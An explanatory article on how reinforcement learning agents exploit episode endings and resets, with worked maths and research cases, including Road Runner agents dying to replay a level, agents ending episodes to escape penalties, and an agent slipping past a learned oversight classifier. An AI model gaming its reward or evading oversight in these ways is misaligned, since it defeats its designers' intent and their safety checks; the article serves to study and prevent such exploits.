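# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Exploit the Ending and Resetting of Episodes, and Which Rules Prevent It

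## What are an episode, an ending and a reset in agent training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly in this way, and developers now use the method to teach language models mathematics and coding. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each episode, the program starts from some initial situation and acts until a rule ends the run, and then it starts again. The rules for ending and restarting determine which rewards the program can still collect and which penalties it can avoid. If those rules have loopholes, a program can score higher by exploiting them than by doing the task.

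### Agent, environment and return

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on, such as a board game, a simulated robot body or a computer with files on it. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state (such as the positions of the pieces or the angles of a robot's joints), chooses an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

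What counts is the reward over the whole run, not just at the next step. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this total the return. Counted from the start of an episode, it is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \dots$$

Here $G$ is the return, $R_1$ is the reward that follows the first action, $R_2$ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The return from any later step is the same sum with that step treated as the first. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each reward one more time than the reward before it. All rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$, and only the next one counts when $\gamma = 0$. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many runs. The expected return from a given state is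 that state's value.

Discounting can substantially lower the return even in a short episode. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 10. The shortest route takes eight steps, so the best return without discounting is 10 − 7 × 0.1 = 9.3. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the final reward shrinks to about 6.98 and the seven penalties total about 0.60, so the best return is 6.38.

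### Episodic and continuing tasks

Tasks that end naturally, such as a chess game or a trip through a maze, are called episodic tasks. Their episodes can vary in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on both the chatbot's choices and the user's replies. A continuing task, such as keeping a chemical process at the right temperature, has no natural last step.

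In a continuing task, an agent that receives +1 at every step has an infinite return, and so does an agent that receives +2, so a plain sum of rewards cannot rank one above the other. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 fixes this by making the return finite. A constant +1 then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Maximising the average reward per step also works. An episodic task can do without discounting, provided that its episodes actually end.

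The same formula can cover both if we treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and in which every reward is zero. A run that earned +1, +1, +1 and then ended becomes +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the total is still 3.

The absorbing state is an imaginary state used to calculate the return. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a chain of three states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and moving right from the third state ends the episode, so the shortest run from the first state has a return of −3. An agent that really stayed in the absorbing state could never begin a second episode, so in practice the training loop, the program that starts, steps, ends and resets episodes, moves it to a start state. White's alternative removes the absorbing state by making the last move lead straight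 back to the first state, with a discount factor of zero on that transition. All later rewards are then multiplied by zero, so the return is still −3.

In both versions, the sum excludes any rewards and penalties that would have come after the ending, so the agent gets zero for that time. Zero is worse than continuing for an agent with good rewards ahead, but better for one that faces mostly penalties.

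### Termination, truncation and reset

A termination is an ending that is part of the task, such as success, failure or death. In chess, checkmate is a termination. A truncation is a cut-off imposed from outside the task, as when the chess club closes for the night and the players leave a game they could have continued. Truncations usually come from a limit on the number of training steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library of that name, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. Its environments report terminations and truncations separately, where older versions had a single "done" signal.

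The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, counts a time limit as a termination rather than a truncation when the limit is part of the task. By that rule, a chess game terminates when a player's clock runs out, because the clock is part of the game.

Whether an ending is labelled a termination or a truncation can change how the agent should behave just before it. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing by driving so fast that the car would crash just beyond the line, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, and so more safely and a little more slowly.

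A reset returns the environment to a starting state for a new episode. In chess, the players reset the game by putting the pieces back on their starting squares. Towers and colleagues treat a reset as a fresh draw from a fixed distribution of starting states, which implies that nothing about the last episode can affect the next. In practice, a reset restores only a chosen set of things. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for Gymnasium environments, a reset normally leaves the random-number generator as it was. This has a legitimate purpose, because restarting the generator from the same seed would make every episode begin in the same way. Still, it is a small example of persistent state, which is anything that a reset fails to restore and that lets one episode affect the next.

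Designers choose these rules, and the choice is not always obvious. Simulated walking robots commonly have a minimum height. If the torso drops below it, the episode ends and the robot returns to its starting pose. Dharna and colleagues explain that the rule saves computing time and keeps a long spell of thrashing on the floor from obscuring the good steps before it. When Batra and colleagues removed the rule in a search for unusual gaits, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Because a fallen robot can keep moving, the height rule looks much more like a truncation if the task is only to move forward, but it is a termination if the task is to walk upright.

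### Four strategies that use these rules

Ending early means terminating the episode, by quitting or even by failing on purpose, because the rest of the episode is worth less than the ending. Pausing means keeping the episode open without making progress, to avoid a loss or a verdict. Farming respawns means repeatedly collecting reward from players, enemies or items that come back within the same episode. In OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, for example, a boat circled a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Using persistent state means benefiting in one episode from what an earlier episode left behind.

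### Incentives and learning errors

An agent may keep ending its episodes early because this gives the highest return as the designer specified it. The agent then has an incentive to quit, and a perfect learning algorithm would quit too. Alternatively, doing the task may give a higher return that the algorithm has misestimated, in which case quitting is a learning error.

Two cells in Jueng's grid are pits that end the episode, normally with a terminal payoff (the reward for ending the episode in a given way) of −10. Jueng changed that payoff to +5 and then to +20, and trained agents with Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell. After every step, it corrects an entry using the reward just received and the table's own estimate of the next cell's value. Using such an estimate in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping. At both payoffs,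 all ten training runs, each with a different random seed, produced an agent that walked into a pit.

The grid is small enough that Jueng could also compute the best possible policy and compare it with the learned one. The nearest pit is four steps from the start. With a payoff of +5, the pit is worth 5 × 0.95³ minus three discounted step costs, or about 4.00, while the goal is worth 6.38, so walking into the pit was a mistake under the rewards Jueng had written. The pit is closer than the goal, and falling in ends the episode before the agent can find anything better, so the goal's value rarely spreads back to the table entries near the start. With a payoff of +20, the pit is worth 16.86, and walking into it is the best policy, as it is for any payoff above 7.774. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, which is easy to do because both agents end up in a pit.

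The usual terms for exploits describe only the incentive. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they trace it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduces a master list of reported cases, restricts the term to clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions".

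The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. Better exploration would have fixed the +5 agent's behavior but not the +20 agent's, which resulted from the payoff. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so better algorithms tend to expose incentive problems even as they remove learning errors. Some learning errors also come from how the algorithm handles endings. Pardo and colleagues describe treating a training time limit as a real ending as a common mistake, because the algorithm then assigns no value to rewards that were still available after the limit.

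Researchers usually can't compute the best policy outside toy grids, so the diagnosis has to rely on weaker comparisons. One is to check whether the exploit outscores the best known intended play. By circling, OpenAI's boat scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This is good evidence that the game's scoring favored circling over intended play, though a third strategy might score higher still.

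### The example task

The example task from here on is an invented one in which an attempt lasts 10 steps. With probability 0.6 the attempt succeeds and the agent earns a terminal payoff of +10. Otherwise it fails and the agent receives a terminal payoff of −20. Instead of trying, the agent can quit at once, which ends the episode with no payoff, or pause, doing nothing until the episode ends at step 100. There is no discounting and, for now, no step reward, meaning a fixed reward or penalty at every step whatever the agent does.

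| Choice | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Quit at once | straight to the absorbing state | 0 |
| Pause until step 100 | 100 rewards of zero | 0 |

Quitting and pausing both score higher than trying. Over a thousand attempts, roughly 600 successes add 6,000 to the total reward and 400 failures subtract 8,000, so an agent that never tries finishes about 2,000 ahead. This gives the agent an incentive to decline the task, and the more accurately an algorithm estimates these returns, the more reliably its agent will decline. An agent that succeeded more than two times in three would do better to try, but one that has learned to quit gets no practice, so its success rate has little chance to rise that far.

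Whether this is an exploit depends on why the designer chose −20. If a failure really does twice as much harm as a success does good, an agent with these odds should decline the task. If the designer chose −20 only to encourage care and still wanted the agent to attempt the task, the specification doesn't match the designer's intention, and fixing it would mean changing the payoffs or the rules on quitting and pausing. Quitting and pausing both give a return of exactly 0, so the agent has no reward-based reason to prefer either. Any step reward, positive or negative, would break the tie.

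## Why can ending an episode early pay?

In the example task, a step reward breaks the tie between quitting and pausing. The attempt lasts 10 steps, the pause lasts 100, and quitting at once collects no step reward at all, so the expected returns become:

| Step reward | Attempt | Quit at once | Pause until step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −12 | 0 | −100 |

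The rewards for success and failure are the same in every row, yet quitting goes from the worst choice to the best. No constant step reward makes the attempt the best choice, because the attempt beats quitting only if the step reward is above 0.2 and beats pausing only if it is below about −0.022.

### What a constant does to the return

Suppose a designer adds a constant $k$ to every reward. In a task that never ends, the return from any state changes by

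$$k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

The change is the same for every policy and every state, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

If the episode ends after $n$ steps, the sum stops after $n$ terms. Call it $S$. Multiplying $S$ by $\gamma$ and subtracting the result from $S$ cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves $S - \gamma S = k - \gamma^n k$, and therefore

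$$S = \frac{k(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}$$

This amount depends on $n$. With $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode of 10 steps gains about 9.6, an episode of 100 steps gains about 63.4, and an endless one gains 100. Without discounting, the gain is $kn$. The constant therefore favours policies that prolong the episode if it is positive and policies that shorten it if it is negative.

The two formulas differ by $k\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the absorbing state would have contributed if the designer had added $k$ there as well. By adding $k$ to every reward except the zeros after the ending, the designer changed the value of ending relative to carrying on.

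*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all possible runs from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition. Tasks that stop when the agent reaches a goal typically don't, because a better agent gets there sooner.

Constants often enter a reward for reasons unrelated to endings. A designer may subtract a small amount at each step to encourage speed. Some training methods subtract the average reward from every reward to make learning faster, which is safe in an endless task but can change whether ending early is worthwhile in a task that can end. When a program learns the reward from people's preferences between short clips, the data may not determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking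 it for Reward* (2023) notes that whether ending is desirable can then depend on an arbitrary constant. Imitation learning, where the program infers a reward from demonstrations, has a similar weakness.

### How large a penalty has to be

An agent gains by ending an episode whenever the terminal reward is higher than the value of continuing. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, that $\gamma = 0.99$, and that the agent cannot reach a goal. Continuing forever then has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If ending the episode carries a one-time penalty of 50, the agent does better by ending it.

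Waiting before paying doesn't help. If the agent pays a penalty $P$ after $t$ further steps, its return is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^t P = -100 + \gamma^t(100 - P)$$

When $P$ is below 100, the last term is positive and is largest at $t = 0$, so the best plan is to end at once. When $P$ is above 100, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the best plan is never to end. With a penalty of 50, for example, ending now is worth −50 and ending after 100 steps is worth about −82. No penalty gives the agent a reason to continue for a while and then end the episode. The best policy for this agent is therefore the same with a penalty of 99 as with a penalty of 1.

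The threshold also rises with the discount factor, from 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A designer who raises $\gamma$ to make the agent more far-sighted can therefore make an adequate penalty too small without changing the reward.

A reachable goal lowers the penalty needed to stop an agent from quitting. If the agent can reach a goal in 50 steps and receive a reward of 20 there, the steps contribute about −39.5 and the goal about 12.2 after discounting, for a total of about −27. Any penalty for quitting above 27 then makes it better to continue to the goal. But this helps only an agent that has already found the goal. One that hasn't may estimate a return of −100 for every route, and it will quit at penalties that would keep a better-informed agent going.

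### Trained agents and shifted rewards

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) directly tested the effect of adding a constant to the reward. One simulated task was to balance a double pendulum, which is two poles joined end to end. The usual reward is positive and at most 10 per step. Kobayashi trained agents on this reward and on the same reward minus 10 at every step, using two learning algorithms and twelve random seeds for each condition. As is standard, the value after an episode ended was zero.

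With the first algorithm, the average return was about 5,501 under the original reward and about 36 under the shifted one. With the second, the figures were about 8,662 and 36. All four must have been measured on the original scale, since the shifted rewards cannot add up to a positive number. An agent earns at most 10 per step on that scale, so it gets a return of 36 by letting the poles fall after roughly four steps.

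Kobayashi attributes the collapse to the algorithm, which "overestimates" the value after the ending by setting it to zero, and writes that a constant offset should in theory leave the best policy unchanged. That theory applies if the task continues. If a fall ends the task, zero is the correct value and each extra step of balancing under the shifted reward can only lower the return, so the agents that toppled at once were responding to an incentive. But if the simulation stops at a fall only for convenience, the zero is a learning error, because the poles would have kept incurring negative rewards on the floor.

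Kobayashi's remedy gives the algorithm a deliberately low estimate of the value after an ending. This raised the average returns under the shifted reward to about 6,020 and 8,132. In effect, the remedy adds a penalty for ending that adjusts itself during training, so it also changes what the agent is maximising.

The same thing happened on a physical robot. Kobayashi hung a chain of five motorised joints from a bar and trained it to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was negative at every step, and the episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. In three trials with the value after failure set to zero, the agents learned to exceed this limit as fast as possible. Agents trained without any special treatment of endings also kept failing, because the reward did not depend on the current. Only the agents with the lowered estimate learned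 to swing.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports a similar problem in a simpler pendulum task, where combining early termination with penalties created a false optimum in which the pendulum moves toward a state that ends the episode, avoiding further penalties. The paper argues that earlier work had not sufficiently stressed the danger of termination when rewards can be negative. Many robot tasks include an "alive bonus", a positive reward for every step before the episode ends, which gives the agent a reason to continue.

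### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this result for idealised agents. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent that no computer could run. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture of all the environments it considers possible, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1.

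Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the chances of all possible next percepts add up to 0.9, then with probability 0.1 no percept arrives. The agent can't act without one, so the interaction stops. For an environment $\mu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the probability of death at the next step is

$$L_\mu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible percept $e$.

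A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept forever. Theorem 5 shows that, for an agent that maximises value, this model is equivalent to the one with missing probability, provided that the death state gives zero reward. The proof adds a death percept to the environment, assigns it the missing probability and sets its reward to zero. The terms this adds to the value are all zero, so every policy keeps the value it had. An agent can therefore act as though death had a value of zero even though nobody specified that value.

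AIμ is a version of the agent that knows the true environment from the start. If an action leads to certain death, all the probabilities used to calculate its value are zero, so its value is zero (Lemma 6). Suppose rewards are never negative and some other action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so AIμ avoids the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that isn't certainly fatal has a value below zero, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

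Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the usual range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0. Death still counts as a reward of 0, so it changes from the worst possible outcome to the best, although the agent's preferences among outcomes it survives stay the same. If the designer represented death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 from its reward too, the agent would behave as before.

The proofs rely on several assumptions:

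- The agent knows the true environment, including which actions are fatal.
- Death is certain and immediate. An agent with non-negative rewards may still accept a risk of death. If a safe action is worth 10 and a gamble is worth 30 with an even chance of death, the gamble is worth 15 and the agent takes it.
- All rewards are bounded and have the same sign. With a mixture of signs, the choice depends on whether the expected total from surviving is above or below zero.
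- The reward after death stays at zero when the other rewards move.

An agent that learns about its environment can underestimate danger because it never observes its own death. Every risky step that AIXI survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, even if the real danger remains. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it always stays away from a cliff edge, it gathers no evidence that jumping is safe.

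Martin and colleagues also suggest that designers could use negative rewards to build an agent that prefers its own termination. Once it became able to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further. They describe the proposal as tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, since it would need a way to destroy itself without harming anyone else.

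### Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed for points while a coyote chases it. Losing a life doesn't end the game, so the value of dying depends on what comes next. Agents learned to die at a precise moment that sent them back to replay part of Level 1, where they scored more than they could on Level 2. Dying to respawn, as here, benefits an agent when the replay is worth more than continuing, whereas an ending with no replay is worth zero.

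The incentive depended on the agents' skill. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain that Level 2 takes a long time to master, and call the exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. An agent that plays Level 2 badly earns more reward by dying than by playing on. With more practice, it might earn even more by playing Level 2 well, so the exploit is partly a failure to explore.

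Saunders and colleagues tested whether human oversight could keep an agent from ever making a catastrophic mistake, and counted any death on Level 1 as one. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the game and blocked actions that were about to kill the agent. The researchers then trained an image classifier on the person's decisions to take over the blocking. This worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a different way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The classifier presumably missed the danger because the position looked unlike its training examples.

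The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for the agent with no oversight.

They also tried a penalty without blocking. In Road Runner and in Pong, another Atari game, they set the penalty far above the largest discounted return an agent could earn in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Road Runner, the penalty exceeded that return by 15,000. The catastrophe rate dropped but didn't appear to be approaching zero in either game, and at random times the Road Runner agent got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly.

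Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong, where the agent was forbidden to move the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Once the agent learned to avoid that area, it stopped seeing examples of the penalty and gradually forgot about it. Its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The rate of attempts fell when the researchers stopped the agent's learning, and reached zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. A large enough penalty removed the incentive but did not fix the learning error.

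In a third game, Space Invaders, the penalty for a catastrophe couldn't be large enough because the learning algorithm converted every reward to +1 or −1, a common way of keeping training stable. The penalty could therefore be no larger than a single ordinary reward.

### Ending a rollout as a penalty

Robotics researchers often end the rollout when a robot falls so that the lost future reward acts as a penalty. This works only while continuing is worth more than zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that would have earned +1 per step loses up to 100 points of future reward by falling, so no explicit penalty is needed. But if it would have received −1 per step, falling saves it up to 100 points.

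For example, an episode for a simulated walker ends when its torso drops below a minimum height. Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot thrashing on the floor would keep collecting penalties for the energy it used. Ending the episode at the fall spares the robot those penalties, so the cut-off discourages falling only because walking yields more than zero reward.

Batra and colleagues were looking for varied gaits as well as fast ones when they removed the cut-off and their humanoid began sliding on its hips. Their algorithm searched for gaits covering every possible share of time that each foot could spend on the ground. They had assumed that a share of zero was impossible, but the sliding robot came close to it with both feet. The cut-off had therefore kept the algorithm from finding a workable way of moving. This isn't evidence that sliding earns more reward than walking, because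 the search rewarded new behaviour for its own sake.

When continuing an episode is not clearly worth more than zero, designers can add a reward or penalty for ending it. For example, if a robot balancing a pole receives +1 for each step the pole stays upright, ending the episode is already a penalty because the robot loses future rewards. A reward of 0 for each step and −1 for a fall also works with discounting, because a later fall then reduces the return less. Without discounting, a fall reduces the return by 1 whenever it happens, so a robot that can't balance the pole forever has no reason to delay the fall.

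Some designs discourage early endings through both an explicit penalty and the loss of future rewards. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trains a wheeled robot to back away when the ground collapses. A fall ends the episode and subtracts 4 points, whereas completing the retreat earns at least 20. Much of the loss from falling therefore comes from missing the chance to finish.

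If every ending lowers the robot's total reward, the robot may avoid the part of the task where it could fall. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on stepping stones and balance beams, a robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. It also ends the episode immediately if the torso touches the ground or an obstacle, but with a probability of only 0.01 per step if the robot tilts more than 63 degrees. A tilted robot therefore has an average of 100 steps to regain its balance, which gives it a chance to learn how.

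### Termination in proportion to the violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turned random endings into a general way of enforcing limits on a robot. (The name stands for "constraints as terminations".) They trained Solo-12, a four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque and the force with which a foot hits the ground. Each limit has a violation $c_i^+$, which is zero while the robot stays within the limit. At every step, the termination probability is

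$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ sets how severe the worst violation can be. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies the rewards from that step onwards by $1 - \delta$, as though the episode had ended with probability $\delta$.

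If the robot's future is worth 100, a violation with $\delta = 0.05$ takes away 5 points. If its future is worth −100, the same violation adds 5 points. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. They note that a designer can meet this condition for any reward with a lower bound by adding a constant, so their method uses the same shift that causes trouble elsewhere.

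The gradual scale mattered. On flat ground in simulation, agents whose future rewards stopped at every violation earned zero reward. Almost everything an untrained robot does breaks one of 60 limits, so these agents had little chance to learn. With graded probabilities, the average return was 682.9 and the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for an existing method for learning under constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for the most dangerous violations, such as collisions of the knees or body. For the rest, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore first and comply later. *SoloParkour* (2024) reused this scheme for climbing and jumping, and took the square root of each violation to reduce the method's sensitivity to extreme values.

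In the more recent *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) compared termination with penalties subtracted from the reward as ways to enforce the same limits. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to follow speed commands over rough ground with as little energy as possible. The violation rate for whichever limit the robot broke most was 0.50% with termination, 1.9% with penalties, and 53.4% with no limits. The policies trained with termination and with penalties crossed terrain of similar difficulty.

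The comparison is somewhat uneven. Kordos and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths, and only one produced a stable trot. They trained three seeds at that strength, compared with twelve for the termination version. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. Still, a designer using penalties has to find a weight that balances each violation against the task, whereas the expected loss from a given termination probability automatically scales with the reward at stake.

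Their reward also shows how easily the assumption behind the method can fail. It is a positive term for following the command minus a penalty for mechanical power, and the penalty grows during training. If the penalty outweighed the positive term for long enough, the agent could benefit from breaking a limit to avoid further penalties. The low violation rate suggests that this rarely happened.

### When an outside observer ends the episode

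In these robot experiments, the designer knows the limits and writes the termination rule. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study the case where somebody else decides, such as a passenger who stops a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. They call their model a termination Markov decision process, or TerMDP. Each action has a cost that the agent can't see. The costs add up to a total $C$, and at each step the observer ends the episode with probability

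$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - b)}}$$

where $b$ sets the observer's patience. With $b = 5$, the probability is about 0.7% per step when $C = 0$ and 50% when $C = 5$. Good behaviour can have a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes.

Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, and the state after termination gives no reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, since an agent that lasts longer can collect more. If rewards were negative, the car would learn to drive badly enough for the passenger to stop it, because stopping would end the penalties.

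The agent still has to work out what annoys the observer. TermPG, a method proposed by Tennenholtz and colleagues, estimates the hidden costs from when episodes did and didn't end. It then discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the episode will last long enough for the agent to receive them. They tested it in a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking, while a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. TermPG scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for a standard algorithm that ignored terminations and 5.9 for the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for being stopped. In another version, they modelled the passenger on 512 stops chosen by five people who watched recorded driving. There, TermPG scored 8.3, the standard algorithm 4.9, and the standard algorithm with the penalty 7.4.

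Adding a fixed termination penalty to TermPG had mixed effects in simplified Atari games. It raised the score from 9.7 to 11.8 in Space Invaders but lowered it from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. The drop may have occurred because TermPG already counts the future reward lost when an episode ends, so a further penalty makes the agent more cautious than the task requires. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty separately for each task.

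## What goes wrong when the reward is learned and the ending counts as zero?

A designer who writes a reward by hand can see whether it is positive or negative. In imitation learning, a program infers the reward from demonstrations, and the reward's sign depends on a formula that researchers may have picked for other reasons. Because the training code usually still gives zero for everything after the episode ends, the sign alone can teach an agent to prolong the episode if the reward is positive, or to end it early if the reward is negative.

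### Turning a classifier into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning needs recordings of an expert doing the task, but no reward. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the training loop records each state together with the action the agent took there.
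2. A classifier learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. For each pair, it outputs $D$, the probability that the pair came from the expert.
3. The agent learns from a reward that rises with $D$, so it earns more when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's.

If the agent eventually copies the expert perfectly, the classifier can only guess, and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

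Researchers have used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward. The first row below gives GAIL's original formula, and the third gives the one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a related method from 2017. All logarithms are natural.

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

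All three formulas give a higher reward for a more expert-like step. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) explains that if every episode has the same length, maximising any of these rewards brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's. The formulas differ only in how they measure the mismatch between the two.

That guarantee no longer holds when the agent can end the episode, because the agent can then choose between collecting more rewards and the zero that follows the ending. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D$ stays at 0.5, the discounted return from continuing forever is about 69 under the first formula, −69 under the second and 0 under the third. The first therefore works like an alive bonus and the second like a step penalty, regardless of what the expert was doing.

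The AIRL formula can give positive or negative rewards, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent. At $D = 0.1$, the agent receives a reward of −2.2 for each further step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that such agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

### A detour that outscores the expert

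Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second agent reaches the middle, steps back to the start, returns to the middle and then goes to the goal.

Let $r_1$ be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and $r_g$ the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The expert never steps back, so a well-trained classifier gives that move a $D$ near 0, and $-\log(1-D)$ gives it a reward near 0. The two returns are

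$$G_{\text{expert}} = r_1 + \gamma r_g$$

$$G_{\text{loop}} = r_1 + 0 + \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_g$$

The expert's path scores higher only if $\gamma r_g > \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_g$, which rearranges to

$$r_1 < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_g$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02. The reward for the move to the goal would have to be about 50 times the reward for the move before it.

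The classifier's rewards are far from satisfying the inequality. The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so $D = 1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so $D = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3$. The rewards are therefore $r_1 = -\log(1/2) \approx 0.693$ and $r_g = -\log(1/3) \approx 1.099$. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which leaves the ratio unchanged.) The inequality would require $r_1$ to be below 0.022.

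With these rewards, the expert's path returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44. The expert's path would return more than the detour only at a discount factor below about 0.73.

Training the classifier further doesn't easily solve this. If the agent loops more, the move to the goal becomes a clearer sign of the expert, so the reward for that move rises. But with $r_1$ at 0.693, $r_g$ must exceed 34.5 for finishing to earn more than looping, and $-\log(1-D)$ gets that high only when $D$ is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1.

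The same bias can make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The reward came from an untrained classifier that always output 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step and had no access to demonstrations. It still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a program to predict the expert's action in each state.

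### Learning a reward for the ending

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, stops assuming that the absorbing state is worth zero. It adds an extra number to every state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all the other numbers in the absorbing state to zero. When an expert's or agent's episode terminates, the training code appends a transition from the absorbing state to itself. The classifier then learns a $D$ for that state as for any other, which yields a reward $r_a$. The final step is now worth

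$$r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_T$ is the reward for the final action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 99 times $r_a$. Kostrikov and colleagues found that plugging in this formula directly was much less stable than letting the learning algorithm estimate the value by bootstrapping.

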